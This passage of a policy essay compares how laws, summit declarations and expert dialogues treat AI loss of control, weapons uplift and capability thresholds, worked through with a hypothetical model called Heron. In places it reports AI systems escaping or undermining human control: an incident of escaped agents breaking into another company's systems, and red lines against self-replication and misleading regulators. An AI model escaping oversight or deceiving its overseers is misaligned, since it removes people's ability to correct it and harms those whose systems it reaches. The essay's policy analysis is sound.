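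The figures in SB 53 determine which dangers a developer's framework must cover. The law doesn't require the developer to hold back a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A large developer must publish how it defines and assesses thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", so developers still write the capability thresholds, but within a harm threshold set by law. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

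A full risk threshold would state a probability as well as a severity. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing 60 deaths and another has a 0.001% chance of causing a million. The expected deaths are 0.6 and 10, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether either probability is "material".

The harm must also come from a "single incident". Forty linked cyberattacks that cost $30 million each would do $1.2 billion in damage, but they would meet the definition only if they counted as one incident. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" and required the harm to involve "a dangerous capability". Legislators removed both phrases. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version gives the casualty figure as more than 100 people and mentions a duty to hire auditors from 2030,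 which the enacted law doesn't contain.

The billion-dollar figure matches the threshold for a national-level cyberattack in the 2011 risk assessment that Stix and colleagues used to grade loss of control, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because a billion is a round number.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). This was the closest either state came to a legal red line. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*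 (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as finally enacted | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute costs | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if compute costs exceed $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
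| Casualties | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Evading control listed as a route to harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on deployment | If the risk is unreasonable | None | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one that follows California's law almost sentence by sentence. The governor had agreed to the changes in order to bring the two laws closer together, so this is a clear case of borrowing. The new article added a loss-of-control clause that the Senate's earlier text lacked.

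New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and that large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs.

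Some revisions worked against developers by making the harm threshold easier to cross, although crossing it came to matter less. The lower casualty figure covers smaller disasters, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York dropped a requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

### Tiers that the developer sets

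The EU Code of Practice is closest to the companies' own frameworks. For each systemic risk, developers that sign the Code define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and they may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers can use other criteria for risks that don't suit tiers.

Crossing a tier has more serious consequences here than under the American laws. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that developers must leave a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the risk is still unacceptable, developers should add safeguards and reassess the risk, halt deployment or recall the model.

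The developer chooses the tiers and makes the first judgment about whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge that judgment when it enforces the AI Act, but the Code doesn't require every company to use the same biological tier. The 2025 paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes a useful check for any risk threshold: whether several evaluators with the same resources would agree that a model had crossed it. This check tests how clear a threshold is, so a tier could pass it and still be far too high.

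### Grading by use, intelligence and scale

TC260 grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. In its third framework, the committee states this rule as a principle and tells readers to match countermeasures to the grade. It had introduced the three factors a year earlier, and Sheehan and Singer report that it wants regulators in each sector to adapt them to their own field. Because the framework is guidance, a high grade creates no legal duty until a regulator or a binding standard imposes one.

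Here, the capabilities that developers set thresholds for count only as part of the level of intelligence. A less capable system that controls a chemical plant could receive a higher grade than a highly capable one that writes poetry. The same model could also receive a different grade in each setting where it is used, whereas under a company framework it usually receives a single result.

This idea probably originated in China. The country has long graded information systems by how much damage their failure could do, and a cybersecurity committee would naturally extend that practice to AI. Acharya's theory of localisation would predict this kind of substitution.

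### One model under every rule

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. In a trial, 20% of novices produce a sound plan for a biological task using only the internet, and 30% do so with Heron's help, a relative uplift of 1.5. Forty million people in Europe, the United States, South Korea and China use Heron as a general assistant.

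| Rule | Does it apply to Heron? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Compute is three times the EU line |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the company has signed | Uplift, measured against the company's own tiers |
| SB 53 | No | Compute is below 10²⁶ |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | No | Compute is below 10²⁶ |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Not the provision on very large models | Compute is below 10²⁶ |
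| TC260's framework | Yes, as guidance | Use, intelligence and scale together |

The uplift is the only fact here that directly concerns weapons, and it decides the outcome only under the Code. If the company sets its tier at an uplift of 2 and leaves a 20% margin, it has to act at 1.6, so Heron passes. A competitor with the same model that set its tier at 1.5 would need stronger safeguards. Both companies could defend their tiers and might satisfy the Code.

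Heron's 40 million users matter most under TC260's grading. They might raise its grade even if the model gave no help with biology, while a version that only a few dozen scientists used could get a lower grade. The number of users makes no difference under the compute laws, because it doesn't change the number of operations.

If the company then spends another 8 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, mostly to improve Heron's coding, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶. SB 53 now applies, RAISE will apply once it takes effect, and Heron meets South Korea's compute condition. The biological uplift is still 1.5. California requires the company to publish a framework and a summary of its risk assessments, but the company can release Heron. An uplift of 1.5 may fall short of "expert-level" assistance, in which case the weapons part of the definition wouldn't apply.

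If the company had promised extra safeguards at an uplift of 1.4 and then ignored the result, California could fine it up to $1 million, or 0.05% of its revenue. A company that had set its threshold at 3 would not have broken its promise. This gives developers some reason to make modest promises, though publishing a weak framework could embarrass them.

Finally, the company trains a smaller model on Heron's answers, using 5 × 10²⁴ operations at a cost of $7 million. The small model gives the same biological help but is below every compute threshold. The EU could still designate it. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that New York's original bill included models that learned from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. The bill would therefore have covered the small model if Heron's own compute had cost more than $100 million.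 The final law has no such rule, which looks like a gap.

### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds?

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because people care about harm and a capability is only one cause of it. The damage a model could do also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what else they need to do so, and how well society can defend itself.

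For example, suppose analysts think that Heron raises the annual chance of a biological attack killing 10,000 people from 0.10% to 0.15%. The increase is 0.05 percentage points:

expected extra deaths per year = 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5

If a regulator allows one expected extra death a year, the company needs safeguards that remove at least 80% of the increase. A capability threshold would show only that Heron's uplift was below 2.

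If different dangers were measured in the same unit, a company could also check whether its limit for cyberattacks was much looser than its limit for biological weapons. That is hard when one limit refers to software flaws and the other to novices' plans. Like capability thresholds, risk thresholds commit a company in advance.

The main objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. If credible analysts put Heron's effect anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.5 percentage points, the expected extra deaths range from 0.05 to 50. The model then passes or fails depending on which analyst the company asks, and the company has an obvious reason to prefer the lower estimate.

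Koessler and colleagues accept most of this. There is little incident data, and companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers. They suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no single person can steer the total to a desired figure. This helps against manipulation but may not reduce uncertainty. If one panel gives each of five steps a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has a 3.1% chance. A panel that gives each step 30% gets 0.24%, about a thirteenth of the first estimate.

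Better estimates wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British regulators treated an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators set the limit at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, but a 100,000-fold gap suggests that the choice of limit is largely political.

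They recommend defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. That seems sensible while risk estimates are so poor. But capability thresholds still depend on unknown probabilities, because anyone who sets the line at an uplift of 2 has implicitly judged the danger below it tolerable, without writing down a probability that other people could dispute.

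Koessler and colleagues also argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk society should accept. No regulator in the regimes compared here has set an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

### Friction with risk-management standards

Established standards start from risk rather than capability. ISO 31000, a general guide for organisations of any kind, defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety standards, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Under both, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, estimates the risk and compares the estimate with that level. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including its objectives and its role as a developer, provider or user.

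Capability thresholds fit this process badly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that they mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the setting in which it would happen. This makes it hard to explain why a particular safeguard is strong enough, because nobody has said how likely the harm was or how much the safeguard reduces it.

Differing baselines also cause friction. Safety engineers usually distinguish the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains afterwards. AI developers often estimate marginal risk instead, which is the risk their model adds to a baseline they choose. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but require a new system to be at least as safe overall. An AI developer that accepts a small increase in risk with every release follows a much looser rule.

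It is also unclear how to add risks together. The American space industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards and later replaced these limits with a combined one of 100 in a million, which was simple because all three used the same unit. A company can't add a biological tier to a manipulation tier this way, so a model could fall just below every threshold and still pose a large overall risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often leave out any test of overall risk.

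The EU AI Act does have such a test for its separate category of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. Developers of these systems must judge the remaining risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards for these systems, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't by itself create that presumption.

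The Act lets developers of the most capable general-purpose models rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard is available. The standard's writers will have to decide whether to keep letting each company set its own tiers. An aviation engineer would probably find that practice strange, because the aviation regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

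Developers are only partly to blame for the mismatch. Most AI standards predate frontier models and assume a system with a fairly narrow purpose, but a general-purpose model may have millions of uses its developer never planned. The roles in ISO/IEC 42001 also overlap, since the same company may build, sell and use a model, and a customer who fine-tunes it becomes a kind of developer. Aviation regulators can also draw on a long record of flights and accidents. Using their numbers for AI without comparable data would make AI risk management look more exact than it is.

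Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often lack safety margins. This omission is harder to excuse, because a developer can leave room for error without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, and the Code already requires developers to do so.

### Verifiable quantities or company influence

These changes may have occurred because laws need quantities that officials can verify. There is some direct support for this explanation in SB 53. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, taking into account whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. Governor Hochul's complaint about specificity is also consistent with this explanation.

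The wish for verifiable quantities explains whom the laws cover better than what they require. Neither American state defines a "material" risk, and both let developers choose their own capability thresholds. A legislature that wanted verifiable quantities throughout could have specified a test and a score. Compute is also harder to verify than it may seem, because the developer keeps the training records, and revenue is probably easier to check.

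The other explanation is that companies shaped the rules to fit policies they already had. The findings in SB 53 state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, and New York repeated the passage. Both laws require frameworks to cover thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and security, which existing company policies already covered. An early version of METR's example framework combined the third draft of the EU Code with common elements of company policies, which suggests that the two were already quite similar.

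But legislators can copy a company's practice without letting the company write the law. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the law as an attempt to codify an expert group's recommendations, and legislators may have used the frameworks because they had no other model. Companies also had little reason to want the lower casualty figure or New York's 72-hour deadline.

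The provisions that were dropped are more suggestive. Vagueness could explain why New York dropped its ban on "unreasonable" risk, but not why California dropped audits, since an audit verifies what a company says. Company pressure might explain that, but so might the cost of audits or the shortage of qualified auditors, which the drafters had already worried about. Comparing companies' submissions with successive drafts would test this better than comparing the finished laws.

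The evidence so far suggests that the need for verification explains the compute and revenue thresholds, and that existing company practice explains most of what a covered developer must then do. Neither explains TC260's grading very well. Its three factors aren't precise quantities, and the committee didn't adopt thresholds that each company sets for itself, even though Sheehan and Singer list Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to the second framework.

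## How summits and expert dialogues select concepts

Drafters of a summit declaration have less reason to be precise than drafters of a law, because a declaration only needs terms that every delegation will accept, while a law needs terms that officials can apply. The Bletchley declaration refers vaguely to problems of control and to biotechnology, and contains no capability thresholds. The Seoul ministers' statement covers loss of control, weapons uplift and thresholds much more clearly. The Paris and New Delhi texts cover none of these three topics.

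### Four summit texts

| Summit | Main themes of the programme | Loss of control | CBRN uplift | Capability thresholds | What governments promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Concern about "biotechnology" | None; encourages tests for harmful capabilities | Shared research; national policies based on risk |
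| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Models that "evade human oversight" | Models that "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons | Thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards | To work on proposals for thresholds before Paris |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust, governance | Absent | Absent | Absent | Wider access, sustainable AI, more cooperation |
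| New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven themes, including access, skills, science and growth | Absent | Absent | Absent | Voluntary, non-binding initiatives |

Britain's programme for the Bletchley summit included a round table on the risk of losing control over frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) uses only the milder phrase "issues of control". That phrase could describe a model that misreads an instruction or one that nobody can switch off, so a delegation could sign without accepting the argument about machines that resist correction. The drafters were just as cautious about weapons, mentioning only biotechnology, although the executive order President Biden had signed two days before the summit covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

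China signed this text along with 27 other countries and the EU, but it is not listed in the more specific agreements. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that on the summit's second day, ten countries, the EU and a group of companies agreed to work together on testing new models. The same ten countries and the EU are listed six months later in the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The lists don't show whether China declined to join or was not invited.

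China is also missing from the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the only summit text that contains all three concepts. Its passage on weapons reads like an arms control agreement. The ministers were worried about "non-state actors" and "means of delivery", terms from UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which they cite along with the chemical and biological weapons treaties. They left out nuclear and radiological weapons, although the resolution covers nuclear ones.

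The ministers described loss of control in terms of oversight instead of control. They were concerned about a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, so a model could be a concern because of what it tends to do as well as what it can do. Autonomous replication counts only if no human has explicitly approved it.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as a main result of the Seoul summit. But the Paris text, which the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces, contains no thresholds. The companies' separate promise at Seoul to set their own thresholds lasted better, perhaps because each company could fulfil it alone.

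A year later, 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The declaration has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", but the word "safety" does not appear in the text. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and "uplift" appears once, in a sentence about AI's potential to "uplift all sections of society".

### From safety to action and impact

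According to TIME, the summits were originally meant to coordinate governments' response to threats from advanced AI. The French hosts broadened this purpose to "action", and the Indian hosts to "impact". The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with widening the agenda to include economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026 and open to all UN members. The dialogue drew more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritised capacity building, such as skills, data and affordable computing power.

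A country that rents its computing power from abroad, and whose languages the leading models handle badly, has no frontier developer to regulate and may see being left without useful AI as the more immediate danger. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh argues that spreading AI's benefits to the hardest-to-reach people is a legitimate basis for international cooperation and needn't wait until governments have dealt with safety.

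One objection is that these countries also face catastrophic risks. An engineered pandemic would probably do the most damage where hospitals are weakest, and a government with no frontier developer has few places besides the summits to question the companies that build the models. Supporters of a development agenda can reply that the safety summits hadn't given these countries much protection either, since the thresholds promised at Seoul were never delivered. They can also argue that capacity building could include the ability to test models.

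On balance, the development argument is a better reason to add subjects to the agenda than to remove others. Leaders' time is limited, but a declaration with seven themes could also include a sentence on biological weapons.

The Bletchley text mentions human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy, and the New Delhi text mentions none of them, so the shift wasn't a victory for the AI ethics community over the AI safety community. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the summit as more of a trade show than a policy conference but reports that safety still came up in the discussions.

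The United States also helped to move the agenda, for different reasons. Krishnamurthy (2025) reports in *AI Action Summit* that neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement. The Americans objected to regulation that might slow innovation, while the British complained that the text did too little about national security. Both signed the New Delhi declaration, although it deals with national security even less. According to the Oman Observer, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI". His government could sign because the declaration didn't propose any such governance. India also delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures.

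The companies' promises changed too. At Seoul they concerned intolerable risks. In New Delhi one of them was to share data on how people use AI in practice, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

### From safety to security

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The government emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The American centre's assigned priorities are much like the British institute's, although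 its name doesn't mention security.

The Paris and New Delhi summits moved attention away from severe risks, whereas the two institutes narrowed their work to a few severe risks that defence and intelligence officials already recognised. CBRN uplift fits that remit well, at least for biological and chemical weapons, because the danger comes from an identifiable attacker. Loss of control fits less easily because there may be no attacker, but Britain's institute kept working on it and launched an international fund for alignment research in July 2025.

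In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, recalls that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety in the Trump administration's first year. Gewirtz says they took it more seriously in 2026, after Anthropic briefed the government on the abilities of its Mythos model. If so, learning what one model could do to American computer systems changed these officials' views more than three years of summit texts had.

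### Red lines from the expert dialogues

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin founded a separate series of meetings for scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first took place in October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

At the Beijing meeting, in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

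- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons treaties
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

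These red lines cover both loss of control and weapons uplift. The weapons line keeps the comparison central to uplift, since it forbids increasing someone's ability. The lines make clear what is prohibited, but they depend on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently", so someone still has to set the threshold at which a prohibition begins.

The Seoul ministers' statement came out two months later and also refers to replication without "explicit human approval". Three shared words are modest evidence of borrowing, and both groups could have taken the idea from earlier work on model testing. If the ministers did borrow the phrase, they used it only to say that the behaviour could pose a severe risk, whereas the scientists wanted to forbid it. The ministers would also have taken the phrase from a meeting in Beijing and put it in a statement that China didn't sign.

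The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 called for red lines on behaviour that outsiders could verify. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had mostly placed the danger in the future, while the Shanghai statement describes some current systems as able and inclined to undermine their creators' control.

By April 2026 the subject had changed. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that the London meeting concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Participants warned that groups with limited technical skill might be able to use some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. So the scientists' agenda also moved towards security, although no government had renamed anything for them. New evidence about the models' cyber abilities could explain both changes.

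### A shared report and a research agenda

The International AI Safety Report links the intergovernmental and expert channels. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley and, as Bengio and colleagues note, nominated its advisory panel. In their Seoul statement, ministers mentioned the interim version and looked forward to the final one. The New Delhi declaration appeared about two weeks after the second edition but doesn't mention it.

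Experts have used the report more than governments have. The Singapore Consensus began at a meeting in April 2025, and its organisers describe the July 2026 edition as a complement to the report. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who took part as individuals. They include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, along with staff from CAICT, the EU's AI Office and India's technology ministry.

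All three concepts appear in the agenda. For biological and chemical security, the contributors recommend uplift studies paired with "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk". They group loss of control with the oversight of automated AI development, because developers now use AI systems to check other AI systems. They also make society's resilience to failures and misuse a fourth main area of research, arguing that prevention alone has proved insufficient.

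The format helps explain why so many rivals could agree, since a recommendation to study thresholds doesn't require a company to obey one. It also lets an official discuss loss of control as a research question without asking 87 governments to endorse the term. An Indian official contributed to this agenda within months of the New Delhi summit, which suggests that the summit's silence on loss of control is weak evidence of what Indian officials know or think.

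The Singapore Consensus looks like what Star and Griesemer call a boundary object, because a Chinese regulator, an American company and a university laboratory can each take a different problem from its list of research problems. But the term fits only if they then do some of the research together.

### The same few people

| Person | Roles that link the venues |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Co-founded IDAIS; chairs the International AI Safety Report; on the Singapore steering committee; spoke at the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC) |
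| Andrew Yao | Co-founded IDAIS; on the Singapore steering committee; spoke at WAIC 2025 |
| Stuart Russell | Co-founded IDAIS; on the Singapore steering committee; spoke at WAIC 2025 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Co-founded IDAIS; on the Singapore steering committee |
| Xue Lan | Signed the 2025 IDAIS statement; on the Singapore steering committee; spoke at WAIC 2025 |
| Brian Tse | Signed the 2025 IDAIS statement; on the Singapore steering committee; heads Concordia AI, which hosted a forum at WAIC 2025 |
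| Zhou Bowen | On the Singapore steering committee; spoke at WAIC in 2025 and 2026; chairs TC260's working group on AI safety |
| Stephen Casper | In the writing group of the 2026 report; a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus |

At least six of the 14 members of the Singapore steering committee had founded IDAIS or signed its 2025 statement. Because the dialogues, the report and the Singapore Consensus involved many of the same people, their agreement is much weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than three independent endorsements would be.

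Writers such as Casper are probably a more likely source of copied wording than famous committee members, who may not do much of the drafting. Zhou is the only person in the table with a known role in writing Chinese standards, which gives him a chance to bring a concept from an expert meeting into a text that regulators use.

Organisations overlap too. Concordia AI helped run the Singapore meeting's secretariat and co-wrote the Shanghai framework, which sets yellow and red lines. It also publishes much of the English-language evidence about AI safety in China, so it is one of the main observers of this network as well as one of the main links in it. Independent counts would therefore be useful, though Concordia AI's role doesn't make its own counts wrong.

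### Shanghai in 2025 and 2026

The agenda of WAIC, China's main AI conference, gives some indication of what officials are willing to discuss in public. In 2025, one of its main sessions dealt explicitly with safety for the first time. The China AI Safety and Development Association organised that session.

Concordia AI singled out two speakers. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, a leading state institute, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond what humans can predict and control. Yu used the Western list, which includes radiological weapons but not missiles. Framework 2.0, which TC260 published two months later, still listed missiles and omitted radiological weapons, so Yu's speech was evidently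 not enough to change the standard category.

Moving safety to a main session raised its status, but the programme as a whole barely changed. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025 and 15 the year before, out of more than 100. The voluntary commitments released there became vaguer in one respect, since they now covered risks in "frontier fields" but no longer named agents or robots.

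In 2026 Xi Jinping gave the opening speech, his first in the conference's nine years. The day before, 29 countries had founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and includes no major Western democracy. Its agenda is similar to New Delhi's and includes training, computing power and access to data for developing countries. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years.

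Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues disagree about how much loss of control mattered at the conference. Graylin found it largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI companies and thought proposals about it were unlikely to make progress with regulators. He expected more interest in joint action against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons. Paul Triolo came away convinced that Chinese thinking had changed a great deal since 2025. He reports that a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

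Graylin and Triolo could both be right, since Graylin relied mainly on people close to companies and regulators, while Triolo concentrated on research and evaluation institutes, where Graylin also saw growing interest. Four months later, *Qiushi* published its essay warning about models escaping human constraints, which counts against Graylin's prediction, though the essay isn't a regulation.

*Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) is a small example of how Chinese scholars received the international report. It introduced the report to readers of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at Fudan University in Shanghai, three weeks after the report's release. In their English introduction, Liu and Yuan present the report as a guide to balancing risks and opportunities and ask whether the world has become safer in the past year. They name none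 of the three concepts, and the balance they emphasise is a standard theme of Chinese policy.

In July, CGAIG published its own study, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), with Yuan on the team. The study dates its observations from the action plan that China released at WAIC the year before. So the centre treated the international report as news and a Chinese document as its point of reference. That fits Acharya's idea of localisation, although one research centre can't represent a country's scholars.

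### Three initiatives in late 2026

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This idea concerns who makes one decision, so it is narrower than loss of control, which concerns whether people can correct or stop an AI system. The talks lapsed in 2025, according to CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), and the leaders agreed in May 2026 to restart them.

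Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the aim was to ensure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". CGAIG calls this a mutually acceptable account of a shared threat, because it draws attention away from what the two states might do to each other. Bessent's framing resembles uplift, but it considers who has the model, not how much the model helps them.

Analysts disagree about how well that framing works in China. In ChinaTalk, Matt Sheehan suggests that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists and much more about the United States. Gewirtz calls this a bad take because the Party constantly plans for worst cases. He thinks Chinese officials have been less concerned because they doubted that AI gave attackers much they didn't already have. A convincing uplift trial might therefore do more to change their minds if Gewirtz is right than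 if Sheehan is.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in September that the new talks took place under the two countries' trade consultations. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, adds that the two sides planned another round in November and a communication channel for AI. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents. But by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, and it was unclear how serious an incident had to be to warrant one. Each government could therefore decide for itself whether to send a warning if escaped agents broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July.

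In Washington, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. These duties start on fixed dates, not when a model reaches a capability threshold.

The accord's name is an extreme case of a word losing its meaning. Bostrom used "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human. An executive order issued the same day as the accord told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the new term could apply even to simple systems such as spam filters.

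Britain's proposal is closer to the original idea of loss of control. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposes a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but the list doesn't include weapons uplift or capability thresholds.

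Burnham's demand is very close to Xi's statement in July that AI should always remain under human control. Almost nobody would oppose that statement, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing. The similarity might make the compact easier to sign, but Britain and China would still have to settle whether it covers a disobedient agent, a runaway superintelligence or both.

### Do agendas spread concepts?

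The timing of the texts suggests that summit declarations mostly record what delegations already accept. According to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), every EU delegation had voted to endorse the Paris statement by 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, is the same as the final New Delhi text except for small corrections, so the leaders' talks in New Delhi didn't change the declaration's substance.

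A government's signature on a summit statement is also a poor guide to what it believes. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries signed the Seoul statement, which included all three concepts. Twenty-one months later, 25 of those countries, including India as host, endorsed the New Delhi statement, which included none of the three. It's more likely that they were willing to sign whatever a host could get everyone to accept than that nearly all of them changed their minds.

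The EU Code of Practice, SB 53 and TC260's second framework all appeared between the Paris and New Delhi summits, and all three include loss of control and dangerous weapons despite the omissions in Paris. This suggests that summit agendas don't control the spread of concepts, though the evidence is imperfect because work on some of these texts had started before the Paris summit. The texts do show that a concept can spread through law while it is absent from summit declarations.

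The best evidence that summits spread concepts comes from what they set up. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, whose definition of loss of control then appeared in the Shanghai statement and the first Singapore Consensus. The Seoul summit gave companies outside the original three a reason to write thresholds. Even the Paris summit, whose statement did not address catastrophic risks, was the occasion for launching the Chinese association that later put CBRN misuse on the main programme in Shanghai.

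Some of this might have happened without the summits. IDAIS started before Bletchley, and three companies had published thresholds before the Seoul summit. The report is less likely to have happened without them, because scientists alone probably couldn't have persuaded so many governments to nominate advisers.

Early drafts would be better evidence than finished declarations because they could show which delegation added a term and which removed it, but governments rarely publish them. If Britain published the drafts of the Manchester Compact, readers could see whether "human control" changed any government's position or was just the phrase nobody objected to.
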